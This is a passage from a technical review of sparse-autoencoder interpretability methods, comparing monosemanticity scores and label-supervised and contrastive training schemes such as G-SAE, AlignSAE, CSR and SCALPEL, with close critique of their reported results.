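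The comparison with neurons again depends partly on sparsity. After rescaling, a neuron with values spread around zero has a substantial weight on almost every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of the whole dataset, however coherent its top images are. An SAE latent is zero on most images, so its score depends only on the images where it fires.

The score also depends on the encoder. In some encoders all vectors point in broadly similar directions (anisotropy), which makes unrelated images look alike. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average cosine similarity between images as 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A latent that fired at random would get roughly these scores. MS values followed the same order, so they are comparable only within one encoder. The model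 under study is a poor choice of encoder, because a latent is a function of that model's activations and tends to fire on inputs that the model represents similarly.

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which dispenses with the encoder and compares the codes themselves. A latent counts as active on an image if its value there exceeds its average value in training. Let B_n be the set of latents that are active on image n. The Tversky index of two images is

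TI = |B_n ∩ B_m| / (|B_n ∩ B_m| + α |B_n \ B_m| + β |B_m \ B_n|)

where B_n \ B_m contains the latents that are active on n but not on m. They set α and β to 1, so the index is the number of shared latents divided by the number that are active on either image. The score of a latent is the average index over pairs of images on which it is active, estimated from at most 1,000 random pairs. The reasoning is that a latent for bird wings should fire on images that also activate latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent fires on images with little in common.

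This assumption is also the score's weakness, because the score depends on how much else appears in an image with a concept. If an SAE were perfectly separated, concepts occurred independently, and each image had exactly K active latents, two images that share one concept would typically share one latent out of 2K − 1. The score would be 0.05 at K = 10 and 0.016 at K = 32, although every latent would be monosemantic. If each concept activated ten identical latents, this redundancy would raise the score but lower FMS. Filus and Pokuciński found much higher values at K = 10 than at larger K in TopK SAEs, which the score's dependence on K may partly explain.

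On natural images, TMS still agrees fairly well with MS. The correlation across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 in those trained on CLIP. All these tests used one image dataset, in which objects have typical surroundings. The scores may agree less on text, where a name or a date can appear in almost any context.

### Choosing a score

A linear probe on the activations is a sensible first step, because none of the four scores measures separability. If a probe cannot find the concept in new inputs, no single ReLU latent will isolate it, and a low score reflects the model more than the SAE. If the probe succeeds, its accuracy is a natural target for the latent.

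For monitoring or steering one named concept, the most useful scores are the precision and recall of the best latent and the three parts of FMS, with closely related concepts among the negative examples. The Jensen-Shannon score is better suited to comparing whole SAEs on a fixed set of labels, or to finding latents that fire for several concepts but at different values. It needs the shuffled-label control, and the SAEs should have the same width and a similar L0. For vision SAEs without labels, MS is the best choice, computed with an encoder that has low anisotropy and is not the model under study. TMS takes little enough compute to track during training, but its values are comparable only between runs with the same K. Neither MS nor TMS measures how well a latent detects a concept, so a latent that fires on one parrot picture in twenty and on nothing else can get an excellent score from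 both.

Any score stops being a fair test once it is used as the training loss. Training favors any change to the weights that raises the score, and exploiting a weakness in the score is often easier than separating the concepts. With a smooth version of the Jensen-Shannon score as the loss, the SAE could raise its score by making many latents fire on only a handful of texts from one class. With MS as the loss, the latents would learn the encoder's measure of similarity, including its errors.

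Held-out inputs solve only part of this problem. They show whether a latent has memorized its training examples, but they usually share the accidental patterns of the dataset they came from. If toxic texts are shorter than the others in both halves of a dataset, a latent that detects short texts will seem to detect toxicity in both. The comparison by Härle and colleagues has a related limitation, because they trained their guided SAE on labels for the same 26 concepts that FMS then scored. The rise from 0.27 to 0.52 confirms that the extra loss worked as designed, but it is not evidence about concepts without labels. A fair test has to include something that training did not optimize, such as concepts left out of the loss, labels from a different source, or how changing the latent affects the model's output.

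## Training with concept labels

The most direct way to make the loss reward separation is to include concept labels in it. With labels for which inputs contain a concept, researchers can reserve one latent for that concept before training, called a concept slot, and add a loss term that grows when the slot's value disagrees with the label. They then don't have to search the dictionary for the concept after training. But the label term acts only on the slot, so other latents may still carry the same concept. A slot that detects the concept well may also be useless for changing the model's output. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle these two problems.

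### An ancestor from image recognition

Sparse coding, the older technique behind SAEs, also describes each input by a few entries of a learned dictionary, and its usual objective is also a reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Gangeh, Farahat and colleagues (2015), in *Supervised Dictionary Learning and Sparse Representation*, point out that this objective suits denoising but not classification, because it makes no use of class labels. One way to add them is Fisher discrimination dictionary learning, which comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Fisher Discrimination Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*. It gives each class its own block of the dictionary and minimizes an objective that Kong and Wang (2014), in *A Brief Summary of Dictionary Learning Based Approach for Classification*, write essentially as

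Σ_i r_i + λ₁‖A‖₁ + λ₂ [tr(S_W) − tr(S_B) + η‖A‖²]

r_i = ‖X_i − D A_i‖² + ‖X_i − D_i A_i^i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} ‖D_j A_i^j‖²

X_i contains the inputs of class i, and A_i contains their codes. A contains all the codes, D is the whole dictionary, D_i is its block for class i, and A_i^j is the part of A_i that uses block j. The three parts of r_i require the whole dictionary to reconstruct the inputs of class i, block i to do so alone, and the other blocks to contribute little. The within-class scatter tr(S_W) is the sum of squared distances between each code and the average code of its class. The between-class scatter tr(S_B) is the sum of squared distances between the class averages and the overall average. The objective favors a small within-class scatter and a large between-class scatter. The last term stabilizes the difference between the two, which is unstable on its own.

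In one common version, the reward for distance between classes cancels out. *Learning a low-rank shared dictionary for object classification* (2016) uses η = 1 and weights each class average by the number of inputs in the class. The sum of squared code values ‖A‖² equals the two scatters plus N‖m‖², where N is the number of inputs and m is the overall average code. The bracket therefore becomes 2 tr(S_W) + N‖m‖², and the classes stay apart mostly because r_i ties each class to its own block.

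The SAE methods use the reserved part of the dictionary but not the scatter terms. They also share an idea with the 2016 paper, which adds a common block for features the classes share. Kong and Wang describe a related method that has a separate dictionary for each class and no common block, where each dictionary ended up with almost identical entries for the common features.

### Guided SAE

Härle and colleagues, who proposed FMS, also proposed the Guided SAE (G-SAE), which ties each labelled concept to one latent at the start of the code. It is a TopK SAE with a sigmoid after the selection step, so its code is

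f = sigmoid(TopK(W_enc x + b_enc))

The sigmoid squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1, so that a slot's value can be compared directly with a label y_i of 0 (absent) or 1 (present). With C labelled concepts, the complete objective is

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² / ‖x‖² − (1/C) Σ_i [y_i log f_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − f_i)]

The first term is the reconstruction loss, divided by the activation's squared length so that its scale is similar to the second term's. The second, which Härle and colleagues call the conditioning loss, is the binary cross-entropy between slots and labels. Each slot has its own target, so an input can carry several concepts or none. Both terms have equal weight by default.

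After applying the sigmoid, an implementation has to mask the latents that TopK set to zero, because sigmoid(0) is 0.5. It is also safer to exempt the slots from TopK, because a slot that TopK forces to 0 on a positive example has an infinite loss and no gradient to correct it.

Härle and colleagues trained G-SAEs on activations from the third or eleventh block of Llama 3 8B, using three datasets. RealToxicityPrompts contains toxic and non-toxic texts, a second dataset pairs Shakespeare's lines with modern versions, and a third has word-level labels for 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. When only whole texts were labeled, every token was given its text's label. The baseline was the same SAE trained without the label loss.

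For each of the 26 concepts, the most informative latent was the one assigned to it in training. A threshold on that latent alone classified 86% of inputs correctly on average. The ordinary SAE needed about 41 latents to match this, and more than 750 for user names, phone numbers and IP addresses.

However, assigning the concept to a slot did not remove it from the other latents. The local part of FMS is twice the accuracy lost when the best latent is removed, so we can calculate the second-best latent's accuracy from the published scores. In the G-SAEs it was 0.71 to 0.72 on each of the three datasets, close to the 0.69 to 0.71 that the best latent of the ordinary SAEs reached. The label loss thus added a good detector for the concept but left the concept as widely spread across the other latents as before. This is expected, because no term in the objective discourages the remaining latents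 from representing a labelled concept.

Härle and colleagues also fine-tuned a public SAE for Llama 3 with the label loss. It had seen 8.5 billion tokens in its original training, and the fine-tuning took only a few million. These are the FMS@1 values:

| Concept | Ordinary SAE | G-SAE | Public SAE | Public SAE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Shakespeare | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
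| Private information | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

A table in their main text presents the third column as G-SAE supervision during pretraining, but the appendix gives the same numbers for the SAE before any supervision. The two pairs of columns come from SAEs of different sizes, so comparisons across them are rough. Still, the public SAE isolated toxicity better without labels than the G-SAE did with them, and labels added only 0.07 to 0.09 to an SAE with thorough prior training. The doubling of FMS in the main experiment is partly due to a weak baseline. For private information, fine-tuning also lowered the share of the model's predictive performance that survives reconstruction, from 0.991 to 0.897.

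The results on SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests, only partly support the conclusion that G-SAE performs comparably to an ordinary SAE. G-SAE's reconstruction error was about the same on Shakespeare, a quarter higher on toxicity and twice as high on private information. The mean absorption fraction rose from 0.34 to 0.61 on toxicity and from 0.06 to 0.41 on private information. If this fraction measures how often absorption occurs, as its name suggests, the label loss made absorption worse, although the table marks higher values as better.

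For steering, Härle and colleagues discard everything except the slot's decoder direction d. They scale it to the length of the current activation and add it with a strength α, so that x becomes x + α (‖x‖/‖d‖) d. A negative α suppresses the concept. They scored each method by the average of two numbers, one for how far the output moved towards the goal and one for its language quality:

| Method | Less toxic | More Shakespearean | Both | Less private information |
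|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

DiffVec steers along the difference between activations with and without the concept and doesn't use an SAE. G-SAE was never worse, but its lead was clear only for Shakespearean style and private information, and even there the effects were moderate. The unsteered model reduces privacy violations by 0% by definition, so its overall score of 0.41 implies a quality score of 0.82. If steering left quality unchanged, G-SAE's overall score of 0.53 would correspond to 24% fewer violations. Härle and colleagues attribute the good result on toxicity to a factor that adjusts the steering strength to how much of the concept is present. That can't explain the result in the single-concept test, because they fix the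 factor at 1 when they steer only one concept.

### AlignSAE: slots beside a free bank

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, address the weakness that the G-SAE numbers reveal. Their SAE has one slot per concept and a large "free bank" of unlabelled latents, and one of its losses discourages the free bank from varying together with the slots. They first train the SAE for 100 epochs without labels, then for another 500 with all of the following terms:

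| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1 | Squared error, averaged over the activation's 768 entries |
| Sparsity | 0.001 | Average absolute value of the free latents |
| Alignment | 1 | Cross-entropy between the softmax of the slots and the correct concept |
| Orthogonality | 0.01 | Sum of squared covariances between every slot and every free latent |
| Value | 0.5 | Cross-entropy of the answer's first token, predicted from the correct slot's value |

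The total loss is a weighted sum of the individual loss terms. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to memorize 1,000 biographies of fictitious people, with six facts each, and then froze the model. They gave it questions about these people and took the activation at the last token of each question, just before the model answered. The concepts are relation types, such as birth city or employer. For this task, the SAE had six slots and 10,000 free latents.

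The alignment term is the label loss. Softmax turns the slot values z into probabilities, e^{z_r} / Σ_s e^{z_s}, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct slot. This differs from the G-SAE loss in a way that an example makes visible. Take three slots, for birth city, university and employer in that order, and a question labelled "university". The numbers are invented, and the last row is a possible outcome that only one of the losses would prevent:

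| State | Encoder outputs | AlignSAE slots | Softmax loss | G-SAE slots | Binary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.55 | 0.77, 0.60, 0.69 | 1.05 |
| After training | −3, 4, −4 | 0, 4, 0 | 0.04 | 0.05, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.03 |
| All slots active | 3, 7, 3 | 3, 7, 3 | 0.04 | 0.95, 1.00, 0.95 | 2.03 |

Before training, the softmax probability of "university" is e^0.4 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4 + e^0.8) ≈ 0.21, so the loss, its negative natural log, is 1.55. Training raises the middle slot and lowers the others until the probability is 0.96. But softmax depends only on the differences between slots, so the loss is just as low if all three slots fire and the correct one leads by 4, even though the other two should be inactive. The binary loss of G-SAE penalizes this state heavily. Softmax also cannot express that an input contains none of the concepts, so the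 behaviour of AlignSAE slots on such inputs is undefined, while the G-SAE slots stayed inactive on words without private information. In the AlignSAE runs, the average slot values for each relation were concentrated almost entirely on one slot from the middle layers onwards, so the state with all three slots firing did not arise on the questions used.

The orthogonality term is meant to clear the labelled concepts out of the free bank, but an SAE can also lower it by spreading a concept over many free latents. Suppose a single free latent that carries a concept's whole signal has covariance c with that concept's slot. If n free latents carry equal shares instead, each has covariance c/n, and the sum of squares is n(c/n)² = c²/n. Spreading the concept over 100 latents therefore reduces the penalty by 99% without removing the concept. The paper's main text defines the term with correlations,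 but its appendix uses covariances. The difference matters because covariances, like the L1 penalty, fall when an SAE shrinks its values and lengthens its decoder directions.

The value term is the least convincing. For each relation, a small network is trained to predict the first token of the answer from the slot's value, which is a single number. Yang and colleagues present this as a guarantee that a slot contains the fact itself. In their logs, the value loss is about 3.4 after training, the same as guessing uniformly among 30 tokens, so the number evidently does not identify the university or the city.

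### What the slots can read and what they can change

To measure how reliably slots and relations match, Yang and colleagues record which slot has the highest value for each question. The latest version of the paper uses "diagonal accuracy" for the share of questions on which this is the correct slot, averaged over relations. Guessing would give 1/6. At layer 6 of GPT-2, diagonal accuracy was 1.00 on test questions with wordings used in training and 0.91 on new wordings. At layer 0 it was 0.24 and 0.17, probably because every question ends with the same question mark, whose activation at that layer contains little information about the preceding words.

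Diagonal accuracy compares the slots only with each other, so it can't detect whether the free bank still carries the relation. The estimate of how many latents a concept occupies has the same limitation. For AlignSAE, it covers only the six slots, so it could not exceed six whatever the free bank contained, while the ordinary SAE spread a concept over hundreds or thousands of latents. A probe trained on the free bank alone would be a more informative test.

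The swap test measures whether the slots can be used to change the model's answer. When the model is asked about a person's university, the test adds α times the decoder direction of another slot, such as birth date, to the activation. The swap succeeds only if the model then gives that same person's birth date. An appendix describes a variant that zeroes the old slot and feeds the model the reconstruction. At layer 6, success was 54% at α = 1, 85% at α = 2 and 23% at α = 10. The abstract gives 94.8%, but the tables give 84.7%, and a separate count of 154 failed swaps in about 1,000 supports the lower figure. In three quarters of the failures at α = 2, the model's answer was wrong but of the right kind, such as the wrong university.

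Removing one loss term at a time shows that good detection does not imply good control:

| Training | Diagonal accuracy, new wordings | Best swap success | α at the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.91 | 0.85 | 2 |
| Without alignment | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Without orthogonality | 0.69 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Without value | 0.17 | 0.72 | 100 |

In the third row, which omits the orthogonality term, most slots still matched their relations, but the swaps failed. This is probably because the free bank already reconstructs the activations well after the first stage, including the part that encodes the relation. A new slot can then satisfy the label loss through its encoder alone, while its decoder direction adds nothing to the reconstruction. The orthogonality term penalizes the free bank for representing the relation, so the slot has to represent it for the reconstruction to be accurate.

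The last row is strange because the alignment term was still active and should be enough to train a six-way classifier. One possible cause is again the orthogonality term, which slots can satisfy by staying close to zero. The value term may have helped mainly by keeping the slots active. If so, another way of keeping them active would work as well.

The unlabelled first stage, by contrast, mattered little for the slots. Diagonal accuracy on held-out questions was 0.95 with it and 0.97 without it. However, it improved the free bank, reducing reconstruction error by 38% and making the free latents far less redundant.

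Control was much weaker on a harder task. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 to answer questions such as "Who is the friend of the mentor of Avery?" by naming both people in the chain, using 20 relations. Diagonal accuracy was 100% at both steps, but swapping the relation changed the answer as intended in only 7.9% of cases, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. The paper describes this difference as fourfold in one place and as a factor of 2.9 in another; the second matches the reported percentages. They attribute the weak control to the model collecting its answer from many earlier tokens, which a change to one position in one layer can't redirect.

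They also tried 91 relations from FB15K, a set of facts from a public knowledge base. Diagonal accuracy was 96%, and the correct slot came first for 76% of questions with new wordings or people, so detection seems to scale to at least 91 relations. They don't report swaps for this set, and all the paper's results come from a small model fine-tuned on templates.

### Two methods outside language models

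In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to images by supervising both whether a concept is present and where it is. A vision-language model labels whether a concept such as a beard is present, and a segmentation model outlines it. They train an encoder to predict both the presence score and the outline from a vision model's activations. They then freeze the encoder, train a decoder to rebuild the activations from these predictions, and finally train a set of free units to rebuild whatever remains. This reverses the order used in AlignSAE. The free units still receive the whole activation as input, but they are trained to reproduce only the error left by the labelled part, so representing what that part already reconstructs well does little to reduce their loss.

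On portraits, with facial concepts only, the labelled part had a reconstruction error 1.40 to 1.47 times as high in the background as in the face. The ratio was about 1 for a method trained only on whether each concept was present, so the outlines kept background content out of the concepts. Raising the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" also corrected the prediction for many men whom the model had misclassified as women. That test used only images the model had misclassified, so any strong push towards "male" would count as a success. The design has just 36 free units, so it is not an SAE with a wide dictionary. The outlines also restrict it to concepts that occupy a definite place in the image.

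Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tie a concept to a fixed direction while training the network itself, so there is no separate SAE. They test this on a small autoencoder that compresses colours to four or five numbers. A "red" label on fewer than 0.1% of the training examples pulls their codes towards the fixed direction. Removing that direction from the codes afterwards damaged the reconstruction of colours almost exactly in line with their similarity to red (R² = 0.99). Deleting the weights for that dimension damaged other colours too, and similarity to red explained much less of the error (R² = 0.37). Deletion became selective (R² = 0.98) only after they added terms that push all examples away from the dimension early in training.

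The labels had pulled red into the dimension but had not kept anything else out. The same could happen to a slot in an overcomplete SAE, though it is hard to tell from experiments in five dimensions how many labels such an SAE would need.

### Is a slot more than a probe?

One objection to these methods is that a labelled slot is much like a linear probe. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a row of weights and adds a bias, and training compares the result with a label. In G-SAE, this is logistic regression, the standard linear probe, except that TopK is applied and the reconstruction loss also influences the weights. A slot can therefore only find concepts that somebody has already labelled, whereas people train SAEs largely to discover concepts they did not think of. Like any probe, it also shows that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

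In Yang and colleagues' two-step task, for example, the slots separated the relations well before GPT-2 started to answer new questions correctly, so for part of training the slots were reading information that the model could not yet use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective produces the one-to-one match between slots and relations, and that this match need not reflect how the model organizes the relations.

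Unlike a probe, a slot also has a decoder direction, and a good direction for detecting a concept is often a bad one for adding it to an activation. Suppose an activation x has two entries. A concept y adds 1 to the first entry, and an unrelated property n adds the same amount to both, so x = y(1, 0) + n(1, 1). The best probe uses the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel n and leave y. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second entry, which the concept never does. A decoder that reconstructs x from y and n has to learn (1, 0) for the concept.

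The free bank helps produce this result by representing n. Without it, the best decoder direction for a slot that is exactly 0 or 1 would be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which is essentially what DiffVec uses. In the example, this difference is also (1, 0) as long as n is unrelated to y. If n is higher by 0.5 on average when the concept is present, the difference becomes (1.5, 0.5), and steering along it would also change n. An SAE with a free latent for n can still learn (1, 0). So in principle a slot with a free bank is better for intervention than a probe or a difference of averages.

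There is little evidence that this works in practice. In the two-step task, AlignSAE made more successful swaps than a linear probe whose accuracy was nearly perfect, but the probe steered along its own weights, which the example shows to be an unsuitable direction. The comparison between G-SAE and DiffVec is fairer. G-SAE scored 0.98 to DiffVec's 0.97 for toxicity and 0.72 to 0.66 for Shakespearean style, and the two scored equally for both concepts together. Someone who only wants to steer one such concept can try the difference of averages first, which takes minutes to compute.

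The objection about discovery applies to the slots but not to the rest of the code. In the G-SAE for toxicity, for example, the second-best latent fired only on swear words, a narrower concept that nobody had labelled.

### Noisy and correlated labels

Random mistakes in the labels do limited harm. The binary label loss is lowest when a slot's value equals the probability that an input of this kind carries the label. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, a perfect slot has a value of 0.9 where the concept is present and 0.1 where it is absent. A threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answer, although the slot no longer reaches zero. If annotators miss 60% of the true cases but make no other mistakes, the values become 0.4 and 0, so the threshold has to be below 0.4. In both cases, the inputs are still ranked correctly. The labels in the colour experiment were noisy as well as rare,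 and the anchored direction still worked.

Systematic mistakes are worse, because the slot learns them as part of the concept. When G-SAE gives each token the label of its whole text, the word "so" at the start of an insult counts as toxic, although a language model that reads from left to right hasn't reached the insult yet. Härle and colleagues expect such errors to average out over many tokens. But the average is the share of toxic texts in the training data, so with balanced classes the best value for a neutral word is 0.5, not 0. In their examples, the toxicity slot fired throughout toxic sentences, so it detects toxic passages better than toxic words. Automatic labels carry the same risk. Ding and colleagues warn that the labelling models' errors can impose a wrong interpretation on the model under study.

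Correlated labels make it harder to keep slots separate. The G-SAE slots for given names and last names each responded weakly to the other kind of name, presumably because the two often appear next to each other. AlignSAE has not faced this problem, since each of its questions, or each step of a two-step question, involves exactly one relation. Its orthogonality term could make the problem worse. In the two-entry example, the free latent for n keeps n out of the slot's direction precisely when n is correlated with the concept, but the term penalizes any free latent that varies with a slot. The SAE can lower that penalty by moving part of n into the slot.

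When two concepts are correlated but sometimes occur apart, oversampling the inputs that contain only one of them helps separate the concepts. If they always occur together in the training data, no label loss can determine which of them a slot should represent.

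## Training with contrastive pairs

Contrastive training uses pairs of inputs known to have something in common, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, along with other inputs that lack it. Unlike a label loss, it doesn't need a name for every concept or a judgement on each input. A contrastive loss pulls the codes of matched inputs together and pushes the codes of unmatched inputs apart, whereas the standard loss never compares the codes of different inputs. Nobody reserves a latent in advance, so training determines which latents carry the common content. The drawback is that the loss doesn't depend on why inputs match.

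### The InfoNCE loss

Most of these methods use InfoNCE, a loss that van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each input in a batch serves in turn as the anchor. Its positives are the inputs in the batch that match it, and its negatives are inputs that do not. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between the codes of inputs i and j, the loss for anchor i is

ℓ_i = −log [ A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻) ]

A⁺ = Σ exp(s_ij / τ) over the positives

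A⁻ = Σ exp(s_ij / τ) over the negatives

The fraction is the probability of drawing a positive when each input's chance of being drawn is proportional to exp(s_ij / τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favours the most similar inputs.

Suppose an anchor has similarity 0.9 to its one positive and similarities 0.6 and 0.2 to two negatives. At τ = 0.1, the exponentials are e⁹ ≈ 8,103, e⁶ ≈ 403 and e² ≈ 7, so the probability of picking the positive is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. At τ = 0.5, the exponentials are 6.05, 3.32 and 1.49, so the probability falls to 0.56 and the loss rises to 0.59.

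The codes are equally well separated in both cases, so losses at different temperatures are not comparable. Even perfect codes, with a similarity of 1 to the positive and 0 to both negatives, would have a loss of 0.24 at τ = 0.5, but less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.1. The temperature also changes how strongly the loss pushes each negative away. At τ = 0.1, it pushes the negative with similarity 0.6 about 55 times as hard as the one with similarity 0.2, but at τ = 0.5 only about twice as hard. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives most similar to the anchor.

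When an anchor has several positives, the loss also concentrates on the most similar ones. Their exponentials are added before the logarithm, so one very similar positive can make the loss low almost by itself. If two positives have similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the anchor and τ = 0.1, the first is pulled 148 times as strongly as the second. Training therefore mostly brings together matched inputs whose codes are already similar.

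### Why the codes should be non-negative

Two codes have a cosine similarity of zero when the products of their values, latent by latent, add up to zero. If values can be negative, codes that use the same latents can still have a similarity of zero, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. ReLU codes have no negative values, so the sum is zero only if every product is zero, which means that no latent is active on both inputs. Pushing unmatched codes towards a similarity of zero therefore also pushes them onto different latents.

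Non-negativity also ties the result to individual latents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* that a loss based only on similarities is the same for a set of codes and a rotated copy. Rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are just as dissimilar but mix the two dimensions. The rotated pair contains a negative value, so a non-negative encoder cannot produce it.

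To test this, they added a ReLU to the output of SimCLR, a method that trains an image network with altered copies of the same picture as positives. About 90% of the output values for each image became zero, compared with almost none without the ReLU. They also measured how much information each dimension carries that the others do not. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this score rose from 0.69 to 3.87 for the best 100 dimensions (both multiplied by 100). The average over all dimensions hardly changed, from 0.47 to 0.48, so the improvement was confined to a minority of them. These networks are not SAEs because they have no decoder or reconstruction loss.

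InfoNCE does not encourage the autoencoder to use one latent per concept, even when the codes are non-negative. If fifty latents always fire together in the same proportions, matched inputs have a similarity of 1, just as they would with a single latent. Only the sparsity term favours the single latent.

### What the uniqueness theorem requires

Wang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a non-negative contrastive loss has only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the dimensions, and that each dimension then corresponds to one latent class. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, rely on this theorem for Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), which adds a contrastive loss to an SAE. They describe its conditions as mild. For an SAE they are demanding:

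- The two members of a positive pair must be independent draws from the same class. Two paraphrases of one text share far more than their topic or author, so the class that fits them is "versions of this text".
- Every class needs at least one input that belongs to it and to no other class.
- The proof assumes as many dimensions as classes.
- It concerns the spectral contrastive loss, −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²], where f(x) is the code, x⁺ a positive and x⁻ a negative. It covers neither InfoNCE nor a combination with a reconstruction loss.

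The third condition matters most for a wide dictionary. Suppose one latent has the value v on the inputs of some class, and another latent is unused. Giving the two latents the values 0.6v and 0.8v leaves every inner product unchanged, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The contrastive loss is therefore also unchanged, and the solution is no longer unique. A sparsity term can penalize the split code more, since it has a larger L1 sum and one more active latent, but the theorem does not include this argument.

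The first condition also means that the choice of pairs defines what counts as a class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each original input can be its own class. In that case, the theorem guarantees a dimension for every input, and these dimensions are identifiable but useless for finding concepts.

CSR comes close to this extreme as printed. It trains a TopK SAE on the final embeddings of a pretrained model, with four times as many latents as the embedding has entries and 32 of them active by default. Its total loss is

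L = L_recon + γ L_ncl

with γ = 1, where L_recon includes the auxiliary loss against dead latents. In the printed formula for L_ncl, the positive for each code z_i is z_i itself. Such a loss pushes every input away from every other, including two pictures of the same dog breed, and nothing pulls any two inputs together. It also uses plain inner products, so the SAE can lower it by making all codes longer. The formula may be a misprint, but anyone who implements it has to supply real positives.

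CSR is meant to make search faster, and it does this well. Wen and colleagues report gains at equal compute of 9% on ImageNet classification, 15% on text retrieval and 7% on image–text retrieval over Matryoshka Representation Learning, which trains embeddings that remain usable when cut short. They also found fewer dead latents than in an SAE trained without the contrastive term. Training the SAE for ImageNet took about half an hour on one GPU. These results don't show that CSR's latents correspond to concepts, because a code can be excellent for finding similar images even if every latent is polysemantic.

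### SCALPEL: paraphrases of one author against everyone else

SCALPEL (Zehavi et al., September 2026) uses contrastive pairs to isolate the latents for a single author, so that they can be removed without harming the rest of the model's knowledge. The method is meant to address the energy argument, which is that reconstruction favours large background concepts over small specific ones.

They treat each fictitious author to be forgotten as one concept and generate many views of the texts about that author. A language model rewrites the texts with 16 templates, including biographies, encyclopedia-style passages and questions that need several steps to answer. A translation model then translates the rewritten texts into French, Spanish or German and back. Names, dates, titles and relations have to stay the same, so the views share the facts and differ in wording. They also augment the texts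 about the authors to be kept, because otherwise the SAE could learn to separate rewritten texts from original ones instead of separating the concepts.

The loss operates on single tokens. Each token inherits the author of its text, and its positives are all other tokens in the batch with the same author, whether from the same text or another view. This is again a text-level label given to every token, as in Guided SAE, although here the label doesn't specify a latent. Negatives are tokens from texts about retained authors or from Wiki text. (Other methods take positives from adjacent tokens and need no author labels.)

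SCALPEL never uses tokens about two different authors to be forgotten as negatives for each other. Zehavi and colleagues wanted to avoid pushing related targets apart, but as a result SCALPEL separates the forgotten authors only from the background, not from one another. They did find that the same latents were selected for several authors. TOFU divides authors into forgotten and retained at random, so a latent that fires on several forgotten authors and no retained ones probably represents membership of the forget list more than any natural property. This is acceptable when the whole list must be forgotten, but it would be a failure if one later wanted to remove a single author from the list.

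#### Scaling by decoder length

Before computing similarities, SCALPEL multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction:

z̃_q = z_q ‖d_q‖

Without this step, the SAE could lower the contrastive loss by the same rescaling that can make the L1 penalty ineffective. Take an anchor with the code (1, 1) and a negative with the code (1, 0). They share the first latent and have a similarity of 0.71. If the first latent's values shrink to a tenth and its decoder direction becomes ten times as long, the reconstruction is unchanged, but the codes become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, 0), with a similarity of 0.10. The scaled values z̃_q don't change. Keeping decoder directions at length 1, the usual remedy for the L1 penalty, would work here too.

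#### Common and target-specific blocks

One code has to serve two aims that conflict. Reconstruction requires different codes for different words, while the contrastive term favours similar codes for all tokens about one author. SCALPEL therefore has two encoders, which produce a common block and a target-specific block. One decoder reconstructs the activation from both. The total loss is

L = L_rec + λ L_sparse + β_com L_com + β_diff L_diff

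L_com collects shared structure in the common block, and L_diff is the contrastive loss on the target-specific block. Only latents in the target-specific block are candidates for removal.

The split comes from Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, who studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. He paired a position from the program's best line of play with one from a worse line, both starting from the same root position. Each input to the SAE joins the activation of the root position to that of the later position. With c for the common block, d for the differentiating block, and + and − for the better and the worse line, his contrastive loss is

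L = E[ ‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁ ]

where ⊙ multiplies the two codes latent by latent. The first term is zero if both lines have the same common code, and the second is zero if no differentiating latent is active on both. There is no temperature and no comparison with other pairs. Poupart added a loss that makes the common block reconstruct the root position, and another that trains a linear probe to tell from d whether a position belongs to the better line.

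The separation was weak. On new positions, a probe for the better line reached an F1 of 0.566 from the differentiating block and 0.537 from the common block, where random guessing on balanced data gives 0.5. The paper's text contradicts its table by giving the advantage to the common block. In the common block, 153 latents fired on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, and Poupart concludes that the block had partly memorized particular games. He hand-picked his examples of interpretable latents, such as one for threats by a rook.

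#### Selecting and subtracting latents

After training, SCALPEL scores each latent q for each author a by comparing its average scaled value on that author's tokens with its average on the background:

s_q(a) = μ_q(a) / (μ_q + ε)

It selects all latents above a threshold, or the best one if none qualifies, and merges the selections for all authors into one set S. While the model runs, it subtracts the contributions of these latents from the activation h:

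h̃ = h − α Σ_{q in S} z_q (σ ⊙ d_q)

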